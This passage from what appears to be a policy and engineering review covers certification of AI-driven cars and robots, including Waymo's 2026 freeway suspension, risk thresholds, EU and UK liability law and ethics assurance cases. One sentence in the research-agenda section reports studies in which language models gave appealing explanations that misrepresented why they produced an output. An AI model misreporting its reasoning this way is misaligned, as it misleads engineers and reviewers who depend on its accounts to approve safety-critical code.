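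Software relevant to an approval carries an identification number. The carmaker changes the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can check whether a car runs approved software.

These rules work well against lost, interrupted or mismatched updates, but they are less help in deciding whether a retrained VLA is still the model that the authority approved. The carmaker must assess this itself, and the regulation provides no method. Depending on how cautious it is, a carmaker would either apply for an extension after every retraining or cite its regression suite and never apply.

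### When a change creates a new maker

For factory robots, the EU Machinery Regulation asks whether a change is a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change after the sale is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

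Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer, at least for the affected part. Suppose a factory fine-tunes the imagined robot's model to carry trays of hot castings, although the robot's maker planned only for bins. If protecting workers from burns requires a new sensor connected to the protective stop, the factory has to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and carry out a conformity assessment, all without having seen the model's original training data.

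The third condition leaves a gap. Fine-tuning could increase the risk by making the robot drive closer to people, but the change would not count as substantial if it required no new guard.

The first condition gives the maker some control over who is responsible. The maker could declare which loads, speeds and objects are permitted, and a factory that stays within those limits would not become a manufacturer. This is more workable than declaring that customers may teach the robot any skill. That would make every skill foreseen, but the maker's risk assessment would then have to cover every skill, which is impossible.

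### The Waymo freeway suspension

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. Waymo had updated its software five months earlier to prevent this.

Waymo had opened driverless freeway rides to the public a year earlier, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One of its engineering directors said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew about this type of hazard before the first trip.

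The table's dates up to June come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later dates come mainly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
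|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins to return to freeways on 25 June. |
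| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents with closed lanes occur. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrows its cars' operating conditions. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents with closed lanes occur. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. |
| 17 November | The DMV announces the restriction, and Waymo confirms that it has suspended driverless freeway trips in all its US markets. |
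| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. |

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed the restriction by changing Waymo's deployment permit. The DMV called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety," citing the workers, vehicles and equipment in the construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

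The order applies only in California. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and stopped it in all five. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

One of the two recalls covers the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those 11 incidents, so they would not appear in any crash statistics. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

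The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection at an officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. After they passed, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

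### What the updates missed

Waymo's June update reached every affected car within two weeks, so installation does not explain the failures that followed. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Either it did not cover enough kinds of closure, or something changed afterwards. Rivers gives no count for July to September, so it is unclear whether the update worked for a while or failed from the start.

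A staged release would probably not have exposed the fault. Waymo's fleet had eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November. At that rate, a two-week trial in 5% of its freeway cars would have had an expected 0.15 incidents and an 86% chance of none.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 followed a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus would start moving again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known violations had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although schools were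 closed for part of that time.

In the cases of the bus and the police officer, the car reacted correctly at first and then moved off too early. The May flood recall fits the same pattern, since NHTSA (2026) describes cars that slowed down and then drove into standing water. A regression test that ends when the car brakes would miss all three faults. The test has to continue until the bus has switched off its lights, the officer has waved the car on or the car has found another route.

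### The role of learned components

The public documents do not show whether a learned component caused the freeway incidents. In its recall report of 2 July, Waymo left the cause field blank and described the defect as wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A failure to recognise the zone is a perception problem, and Waymo's perception relies heavily on machine learning. Wrong priorities could come from a learned planner, a programmed rule or both.

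The validation layer that Waymo described in December 2025 evidently did not keep the cars out either. If it mainly checks for collisions, it had no basis for rejecting a path into an empty lane. Guarding against this hazard requires information that the lane is closed, which distance measurements cannot provide.

The incidents show how hard it is to correct a complex driving system that includes learned parts. They provide little evidence about whether a car driven by a single vision-language-action (VLA) model would do better or worse.

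### Closed lanes and the limits of an ODD

An ODD can exclude some conditions by location. For example, a car can identify a freeway from a map without interpreting the scene. Construction zones, floods and police operations come and go, so a car can avoid them only if it detects them or receives their locations. If it misses the cones around a construction zone, it also fails to detect that it has left its ODD, so it has no reason to slow down or request help.

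This explains why Waymo's narrower restriction failed. According to Tiền Phong, the company adjusted the operating conditions on 6 November to make cars less likely to enter areas with closed lanes, but three more cars entered such areas three days later. Excluding all freeways is a much cruder limit, but the cars can reliably follow it.

Better information from outside the car could allow a narrower limit. In June, Waymo also introduced measures to identify planned construction zones in advance, which should help with closures like those in Phoenix. For emergencies, California's new rules let local officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Neither measure suits the police manoeuvre on Interstate 280, which the car has to recognise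 by itself because the officers moved with the traffic.

California's approvals also focus on conditions that are easy to describe, such as the service area and the type of vehicle. In August the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan because Waymo was expanding to new areas and using a new type of vehicle. Retraining a model can change the car's behaviour just as much, even if the area and vehicle stay the same.

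### How fast the authorities acted

The DMV changed the permit five days after the incident with the police and two days after the last three closed-lane incidents. It could act this quickly because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate. The DMV did not have to prove a defect or wait for a crash, and it could restrict freeway driving without stopping the whole service. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the change was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

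The federal recall process was slower. In spring, 58 days passed between the first incident in Phoenix and Waymo's decision to recall its cars. Waymo had restricted freeway driving much earlier, so the public did not depend on the recall for protection. But that restriction was voluntary, and in autumn Waymo kept its cars on the freeways until all 11 incidents had happened. If a federal pilot programme replaced state permits, as the transportation secretary has proposed, it would need an equally quick way to restrict a fleet.

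The DMV must now decide what evidence is enough to lift the restriction. The fleet had 11 incidents in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three, if a new version drove the same daily mileage for about 11 days without an incident, the DMV could be 95% confident that it was better than the old one. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 109 days. If the test cars with specialists on board cover a tenth of the former mileage, these periods grow to about 109 days and three years. The actual periods would be longer because the incidents were not independent: several cars sometimes entered the same closure. The DMV could get an answer sooner by setting up a few hundred lane closures on a test track, with arrangements of cones, signs and police cars that Waymo has not seen before.

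## Acceptable risk, liability and the people affected

Even if Waymo proved that its cars enter a closed freeway lane only once in ten million miles, someone would still have to decide whether that is rare enough, and road workers in that lane may disagree with the passengers. Under the human-first principle of Bucaioni and colleagues, engineers should consider such conflicts from the start of development.

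### Is human-first an established principle?

In their abstract, Bucaioni and colleagues describe all three of their principles as established in certification. Near the end of the paper, however, they write that they "propose" the principles, and that frameworks such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C "focus mainly on technical assurance or abstract ethics".

The second description is the accurate one for the human-first principle. The other two principles have a basis in ISO 26262, which requires named approvers and independent reviewers. But neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178C has requirements on fairness, privacy or jobs.

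*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that carmakers usually understand safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", but the standard provides no method for finding out what those concepts are. Its severity classes also treat an injury to a passenger the same as an injury to a pedestrian.

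European machinery law goes further and already makes part of the human-first principle binding for factory robots. It requires makers to reduce the physical and psychological stress on people who work with a machine, for instance by not letting the machine set the pace of work and by avoiding monitoring tasks that demand long concentration.

Bucaioni and colleagues argue for the principle on the grounds that critical systems affect people's lives and livelihoods, while companies adopt generative AI mainly to save time and money. They also say that research on assurance has largely ignored social and ethical questions. They cite Leveson's view that analysing software in isolation cannot show that the whole system is safe. They conclude that engineers can no longer separate their work from its human and organisational setting.

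This is a good argument for raising ethical questions early, when a design is still easy to change. The paper's description of ethical, legal and social concerns as "non-negotiable constraints" is less convincing, because such concerns can conflict. If the factory robot records what workers say to it, investigators can reconstruct an accident more easily, but the workers lose privacy. Somebody has to balance the two, and an assessor who specialises in brake failures has no special authority to do so.

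Elected bodies can handle some of these questions separately from certification. In Britain, driverless taxi services will need the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent, including congestion and accessibility, and covers job losses in a separate chapter on the taxi and private hire trade. Acceptable risk can't be separated from certification, because certifying a car requires choosing a risk threshold.

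### Four thresholds

Human drivers cause h deaths per mile, and a driverless fleet causes r deaths per mile on comparable roads. The subscript g limits either rate to one group of victims, such as pedestrians.

| Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | r < h |
| As good as a competent and careful driver | r ≤ c, where c is the rate for attentive, sober and law-abiding drivers |
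| No new unreasonable risk to any group | r_g is not unreasonably higher than h_g for any group g |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further safety measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth |

Engineers call the first condition a positive risk balance, and whether a vehicle meets it depends heavily on which drivers they include in the average. Koopman (2024) notes that 28% of American road deaths involve alcohol or other impairment and 26% involve speeding. Drivers aged 60 are about 3.5 times safer than those aged 16, and the death rate per mile varies by a factor of 3.4 between states. A fleet in one of the safest states could match the national average death rate and still be far more dangerous than the local drivers.

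The same figures roughly indicate how much stricter the second threshold is. Without the deaths that involve impairment, the 2025 rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles would fall to about 0.79. Koopman also lists distraction (9%) and drowsiness (2%). If none of the four categories overlapped, removing them all would leave 0.39. They do overlap, so c probably lies between 0.39 and 0.79. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 378 to 778 million miles without a death to show that it meets this threshold, compared with 272 million for the average-driver threshold.

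Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft. The department rejected a numerical target because small early fleets cannot produce enough data to test one. It wants to assess behaviour instead, such as how vehicles anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The technology industry association techUK supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, and notes that Parliament must still approve the final statement.

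Assessing a vehicle's behaviour leaves room for disagreement. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with Koopman's benchmark of a careful driver, who sees children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars and slows down before anyone runs into the road. Under that benchmark, the car's reaction time is not the main issue.

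The third threshold appears in the sixth of the ten British draft principles, under which self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under another principle, they should be "considerate around" vulnerable people. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that this wording seems weaker than the careful-driver standard.

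Proving that no group is worse off takes much more driving than proving that fewer people are harmed overall. If pedestrians make up a fifth of all deaths, a fleet must drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing one to show that it is no deadlier to them than human drivers. Even for ordinary crashes, the insurance institute had too few cases to tell whether Waymo's cars are safer for cyclists.

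ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British workplace safety law. Koopman (2023) summarises it as reducing identified risks unless the cost is extreme. It does not compare the car with human drivers. Britain's workplace safety regulator also uses upper limits on risk that apply whatever the cost, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public.

### A fleet that halves deaths but kills more pedestrians

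Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and a driverless fleet that replaced them would kill 50. The last column gives invented figures for the same fleet if the company made its cars drive more slowly near pedestrians.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | If everyone drove carefully | Fleet | Fleet, slower near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
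| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 | 26 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 50 | 42 |

The original fleet causes far fewer deaths in total than average drivers would. It also causes fewer than careful drivers would, 50 compared with 55, but it kills 26 pedestrians where careful drivers would kill 15. An examiner watching the cars near crossings would probably fail them. The fleet also fails the group threshold because pedestrian deaths rise by 30%, even though deaths in vehicles fall by 70%.

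Whether it meets ALARP depends on how much slowing down costs. Suppose the longer trips would cost £12 million a year. If an authority values each prevented death at £2 million, which is close to the figure the British government uses for roads, saving eight pedestrians is worth £16 million, so the company must slow the cars down. If the longer trips cost £200 million instead, the company could keep the higher speed and satisfy ALARP with 26 pedestrian deaths a year, as long as nobody's individual risk exceeded the upper limit.

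Someone who considers only the number of lives lost would approve the original fleet if no better one were available. Most people both walk and ride in cars, so most would be safer. But a child or an adult who never travels by car would face a 30% higher risk and get nothing in return. Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, therefore reject the "tyranny of a narrow net-risk metric approach". They want a driverless car to meet several criteria at once, including a positive risk balance, no transfer of risk to vulnerable people and no negligent driving.

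Germany's ethics commission on automated driving reached a similar position in 2017. It made a positive risk balance a condition for approval, but also wrote in a rule on unavoidable crashes that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

In the example, the group threshold leads the company to find a remedy, and the slower fleet saves more lives than the original one. Protecting pedestrians conflicts with improving the total only if no such remedy exists. An authority that looked only at the total would have no reason to ask for a remedy.

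### Releasing cars early or waiting

The best-known case for early release is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares allowing driverless cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the report's scenarios, and in some it saved over half a million more over several decades. Britain's Department for Transport similarly argues that requiring driverless cars to be safer than a careful human driver would delay the cars and their benefits.

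Most of the gain in such a model comes from learning. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of all miles save only 400 lives a year. The savings are larger if early driving makes later cars much safer, much sooner. That is plausible, but Waymo's repeated incidents in closed lanes show that it isn't automatic. Companies can also learn from test cars with a trained person behind the wheel.

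Koopman and Widen are the most persistent critics of using better average safety to justify releasing cars. Their objection about vulnerable people applies even if the average is known, but nobody can know it before release. Showing even a modest improvement in fatal crashes takes billions of miles, so a company that releases its cars at "10% safer" is acting on a belief, and the cars could just as well be 10% more deadly.

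Early release can also backfire. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman points out that Cruise had to shut down although it claimed that its data showed a large positive risk balance. The authorities also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, so the crash was not the only reason it lost its permits.

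A small fleet of cars could save only a few lives in a year, so few would be lost by waiting another year. The number of lives at stake grows with the fleet, but so does the amount of evidence. This favours a small early release that an authority can stop within days, with each expansion depending on the record so far. Such a release would not satisfy somebody who objects to any experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

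### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, tests this idea. The car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that she had been looking at her phone, which it named as the probable cause.

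The NTSB also found that Uber had made several decisions that left her as the last protection:

- Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier.
- It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.
- The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- When it detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second to avoid false stops.

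In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had working brakes and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. But only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty, and her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove correctly, a task people do badly.

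The imagined driverless car has no safety operator, so blame could instead fall on a remote assistant who has ten seconds to answer a car's request, or on an engineer who approved a hundred AI-written changes that week. The human responsibility principle could encourage this. Naming a person as responsible for every decision protects the public only if that person had the time, information and authority to reject it.

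In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a way to assign liability for harm caused by learned behaviour without having to identify an engineer at fault. Courts would treat the car as if it had a "Computer Driver" and ask whether it drove at least as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. In the case of the child behind the parked van, a jury could decide whether a careful person would have slowed down, without anyone having to explain the parameters of the car's VLA.

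### Claims under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union, by contrast, does not require the victim to show that anyone was careless. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, so the supplier of a VLA can be liable alongside the carmaker. A company that builds robotaxis for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

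Suppose the imagined car hits a pedestrian in an EU city in 2028. She has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". A low average crash rate would not necessarily defeat her claim, because she can argue that she was entitled to expect the car to drive carefully.

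The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's recordings or the safety case.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
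3. If the evidence is still too complex for her to prove the defect or the causal link, the court presumes whichever is missing, provided that she shows it is likely.
4. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

The third step matters most for a VLA because an expert may be unable to say why the model chose its path. The pedestrian only has to show that a defect is likely, for example by showing that the car drove into a clearly visible person in daylight. A company that cannot explain its own model will also find the presumption hard to rebut.

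Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product stays within that control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Retraining a model after the sale therefore does not move the risk to the owner.

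Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The maker of a VLA might claim this for a failure caused by a rare combination of glare and a white truck. The relevant period includes the time the product is within the manufacturer's control, so the defence should become much weaker once the problem has appeared in the company's own fleet. Countries may restrict this defence.

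Under the directive, a factory that substantially modifies its robot takes on a manufacturer's liability, but product safety law, in this case the Machinery Regulation, determines what counts as substantial. Fine-tuning that requires no new guard therefore does not make the factory a manufacturer under either law, even if it increases the risk. An injured worker would have to rely on employment or negligence law, or show that the original maker's product was defective.

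The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so residents of a district where robotaxis do not stop have no claim under it for that alone.

Victims' rights will differ between countries for some time. On 3 November 2026 only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Finland and Sweden had made step 3 easier for claimants by dropping "excessive" from the condition of "excessive difficulties". The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive it. Italy issued its own decree in September 2026,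 which lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, rely on a presumed causal link and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Act assigns responsibility before an accident happens. A company, usually the maker, must register as the "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car needs a person who can take over, that "user-in-charge" cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and the penalties are higher if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

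The immunity directly addresses the moral crumple zone, but it ends when the car hands over control to the user. A user who has ten seconds to understand a confusing scene could still be blamed for a situation the software created. The draft safety principles do not cover the handover, which the Department for Transport plans to regulate separately.

An older law, from 2018, makes compensation fairly quick. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim does not have to prove a defect. The insurer needs the car's data to establish who or what was driving, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to that data among the most significant unresolved issues. British product liability law still dates from 1987. In October 2026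 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed that software and AI should count as products, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the Commission's final report is not expected until late 2027.

### Workers and engineers

People who work beside robots can be harmed in ways that a protective stop cannot prevent. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries were about 77% higher. The robots spare workers long walks and heavy carrying, but workers who stay at one station repeat the same movements at a faster pace. As in the pedestrian example, a single total would not show that one kind of harm was lower and the other higher.

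The robots in the study carry shelves and are not run by a VLA, but the imagined robot could have the same effect if it brings bins faster than people can comfortably empty them. The maker could treat the pace as a hazard and let workers slow the robot down. The factory would also have to avoid punishing workers for using that control, which no machine standard can ensure.

Generative AI can also harm engineers more slowly, by impairing how they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment covered a single short task and tested learning rather than the loss of existing skills. Still, today's junior engineers will be reviewing brake code in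 ten years, and a safety argument that relies on their review holds only if they can find the errors.

ISO 26262 requires carmakers to ensure that people in safety roles are competent. A carmaker could meet that duty by having engineers write some safety-related code and hazard analyses themselves, and by testing whether they catch planted errors. Mechanics will need new skills too. In November 2026 the Institute of the Motor Industry called for mandatory competence requirements for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

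### What the public may see

Cyclists who want to know whether robotaxis are safe for them depend on data that companies often treat as secret. In 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to keep parts of the company's permit application from a member of the public who had requested them, and a court sided with Waymo. Those parts included details of how Waymo's cars handle emergencies and how the company analyses collisions.

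Companies have good reason to keep their models and training data secret, because a leak could save a competitor years of work. They have much less reason to withhold the claims in a safety case, the number of miles driven or the number of incidents. A competitor learns little from the claim that a guard misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, but the public can check that claim against what happens on the road.

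Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive helps only after somebody has been hurt, and courts can keep trade secrets confidential. The British government will have to publish a yearly report on how self-driving vehicles perform. The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA suggests a plain-language "safety contract" that explains how robotaxis behave around ambulances, school buses and blocked lanes, without giving access to the source code. Such a document would be useful if it contained numbers, because Waymo could have promised that the car "responds safely to school buses" both before and after its school-bus recall.

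### Ethics assurance cases

Bucaioni and colleagues recommend "ethical assurance cases", which connect a system's behaviour to ethical commitments, but they only name the idea. Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York developed it in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2024). Their method, PRAISE, uses the same tree notation as a safety case. The top goal of a PRAISE argument is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable.

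Under PRAISE, the people preparing the case identify everyone the system affects. For each group, they set out the benefits, the remaining risk of harm and any loss of members' control over their own lives. They then argue that these are distributed fairly across the groups. Transparency supports the whole argument, since nobody can check these claims without information. Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imagined robotaxi service in a city centre.

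For the fleet that kills more pedestrians, part of such a list might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Risk of death | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Safer and perhaps cheaper trips | Falls by 70% | They choose to ride |
| Pedestrians who never use cars | Hardly any | Rises by 30% | Nobody asked them |
| Taxi drivers | None from the service | Falls if they stop driving for a living | They may lose their work |

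A safety case whose top goal concerns total deaths could leave out the table's second row, but anyone who walks in the city would see that an ethics case without it is incomplete. The table cannot show whether the distribution is fair, and two honest people could read it and disagree.

Data can refute some claims in an ethics case. One example is the claim that the fleet kills no more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, although the fleet may need to drive more than a billion miles to test it. The claim that wheelchair users wait at most two minutes longer than other passengers is easier to test. If the company publishes waiting times, a disability organisation could check this within weeks by booking a few hundred rides. Incident counts cannot refute the claim that the benefits justify the risks to pedestrians, because that judgement depends on how much weight each group deserves.

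The company that writes the ethics case also chooses the groups and the weights, so the case is at least as open to wishful thinking as a safety case. An authority could limit this by letting pedestrians' associations, unions and disability groups add rows and file objections, which the company would have to answer in public. A body that voters can remove should set the weights. An assessor can then check whether the company's figures are correct and whether the fleet stays within that body's limits.

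## A research and practice agenda

An assessor can check a company's figures only if someone has developed the tests and collected the data behind them. Several groups have published plans for this work. They agree on much of what is missing but disagree about how much of the work AI should do.

### Nine proposals under three themes

Bucaioni and colleagues set out one theme for each of their certification principles, with three proposals per theme. The last column gives an existing practice or method that comes close.

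| Theme | Proposal | Purpose | What already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI-assisted design | Collaborative design environments | Engineers and AI agents design together in a traceable workflow | Workflows in which conventional software checks each small change by a language model |
| | Socially traceable artifacts | Every generated output carries its reasons and an accountable person | Requirement numbers in the comments of generated code |
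| | Control surfaces | Engineers set limits on an AI component and define how it may fail | Speed limits and lists of permitted loads for a robot |
| Human control of AI-assisted assurance | Assurance as interaction | People oversee the system as it runs and can step in | Safety performance indicators under UL 4600 |
| | Adaptive certification | The safety case stays current while AI changes the system | The FDA's change control plans for medical software |
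| | Transparent pipelines | Verification continues all the time and others can follow it | Automatic tests of every code change, usually visible only inside the company |
| Ethical, legal and social concerns built in | Value-sensitive methods | Engineers consider social concerns in their daily work | Rules on stress and the pace of work in EU machinery law |
| | Governance models | Engineers, ethicists and regulators work towards the same aims | Local consent for driverless taxis in Britain |
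| | Ethical assurance cases | An argument links the system's behaviour to ethical commitments | The PRAISE method, applied to an imagined robotaxi service |

Most of these existing forms cover only part of the proposal. A requirement number links generated code to its purpose, but not to the reason for the chosen solution or the person who accepted it. For the brake code that waits 0.2 seconds for a steady signal, a fuller record would contain the requirement, the model version, the prompt, the reason for the wait and the name of the engineer who approved it. The engineer, not the model, should write down the reason, because in studies cited by Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, language models gave appealing explanations that misrepresented why they had produced an output.

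Adaptive certification needs the most work for a VLA, because its maker can't describe in advance everything that an update will change.

The Mälardalen University manifesto repeats the agenda and adds an easily checked commitment to document where generative AI was used throughout a system's life. The web page gives the number of supporters as six people and four organisations, but its partial list names eight people, six of whom wrote the paper. The list includes no carmaker, robot maker or regulator.

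### The National Academies' research gaps

The National Academies report deals mainly with learned components inside machines. It lists ten research gaps, including safety metrics for particular tasks and tools for specifying training data.

Two of the gaps concern uncertainty. If a person detector could reliably indicate when it was unsure, the machine could slow down in time. For simple labels, developers can already use conformal prediction, which produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. They take n labelled images that the model has not trained on and calculate a score for each:

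s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct label)

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the value q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If the set for an object ahead contains both "plastic bag" and "pedestrian", the car has to brake.

This method cannot deliver the failure rates that certification requires. The position in the list cannot be higher than n, so developers need at least 1/α − 1 images for an error rate of α. That is 99 images for a rate of 1%, but about a billion for a rate of 10⁻⁹. The guarantee is also an average over images like those in the sample, so a detector with a 1% error rate could still miss a fifth of all wheelchair users.

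No general method exists for more complicated outputs, such as the future paths of everyone near the car. Developers often describe such a prediction with a bell curve around a single path, but the National Academies consider this a poor fit in many cases. For example, if a cyclist may pass a traffic island on either side, the curve can be centred on a path that runs straight into the island.

The committee also wants public benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A model would pass only if its risk stayed below a limit for a whole range of scenario frequencies:

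Σ pₛ fₛ hₛ ≤ limit, for every set of frequencies pₛ in the range

Here fₛ is the failure rate in scenario s and hₛ is the harm. Suppose a car fails once in a million encounters with visible pedestrians and once in a thousand with children hidden behind vehicles, and the harm is the same. If hidden children make up 0.1% of encounters, the car fails about twice per million encounters. Near a school, where they might make up 1%, the same model fails about 11 times per million, a difference that a citywide average would hide.

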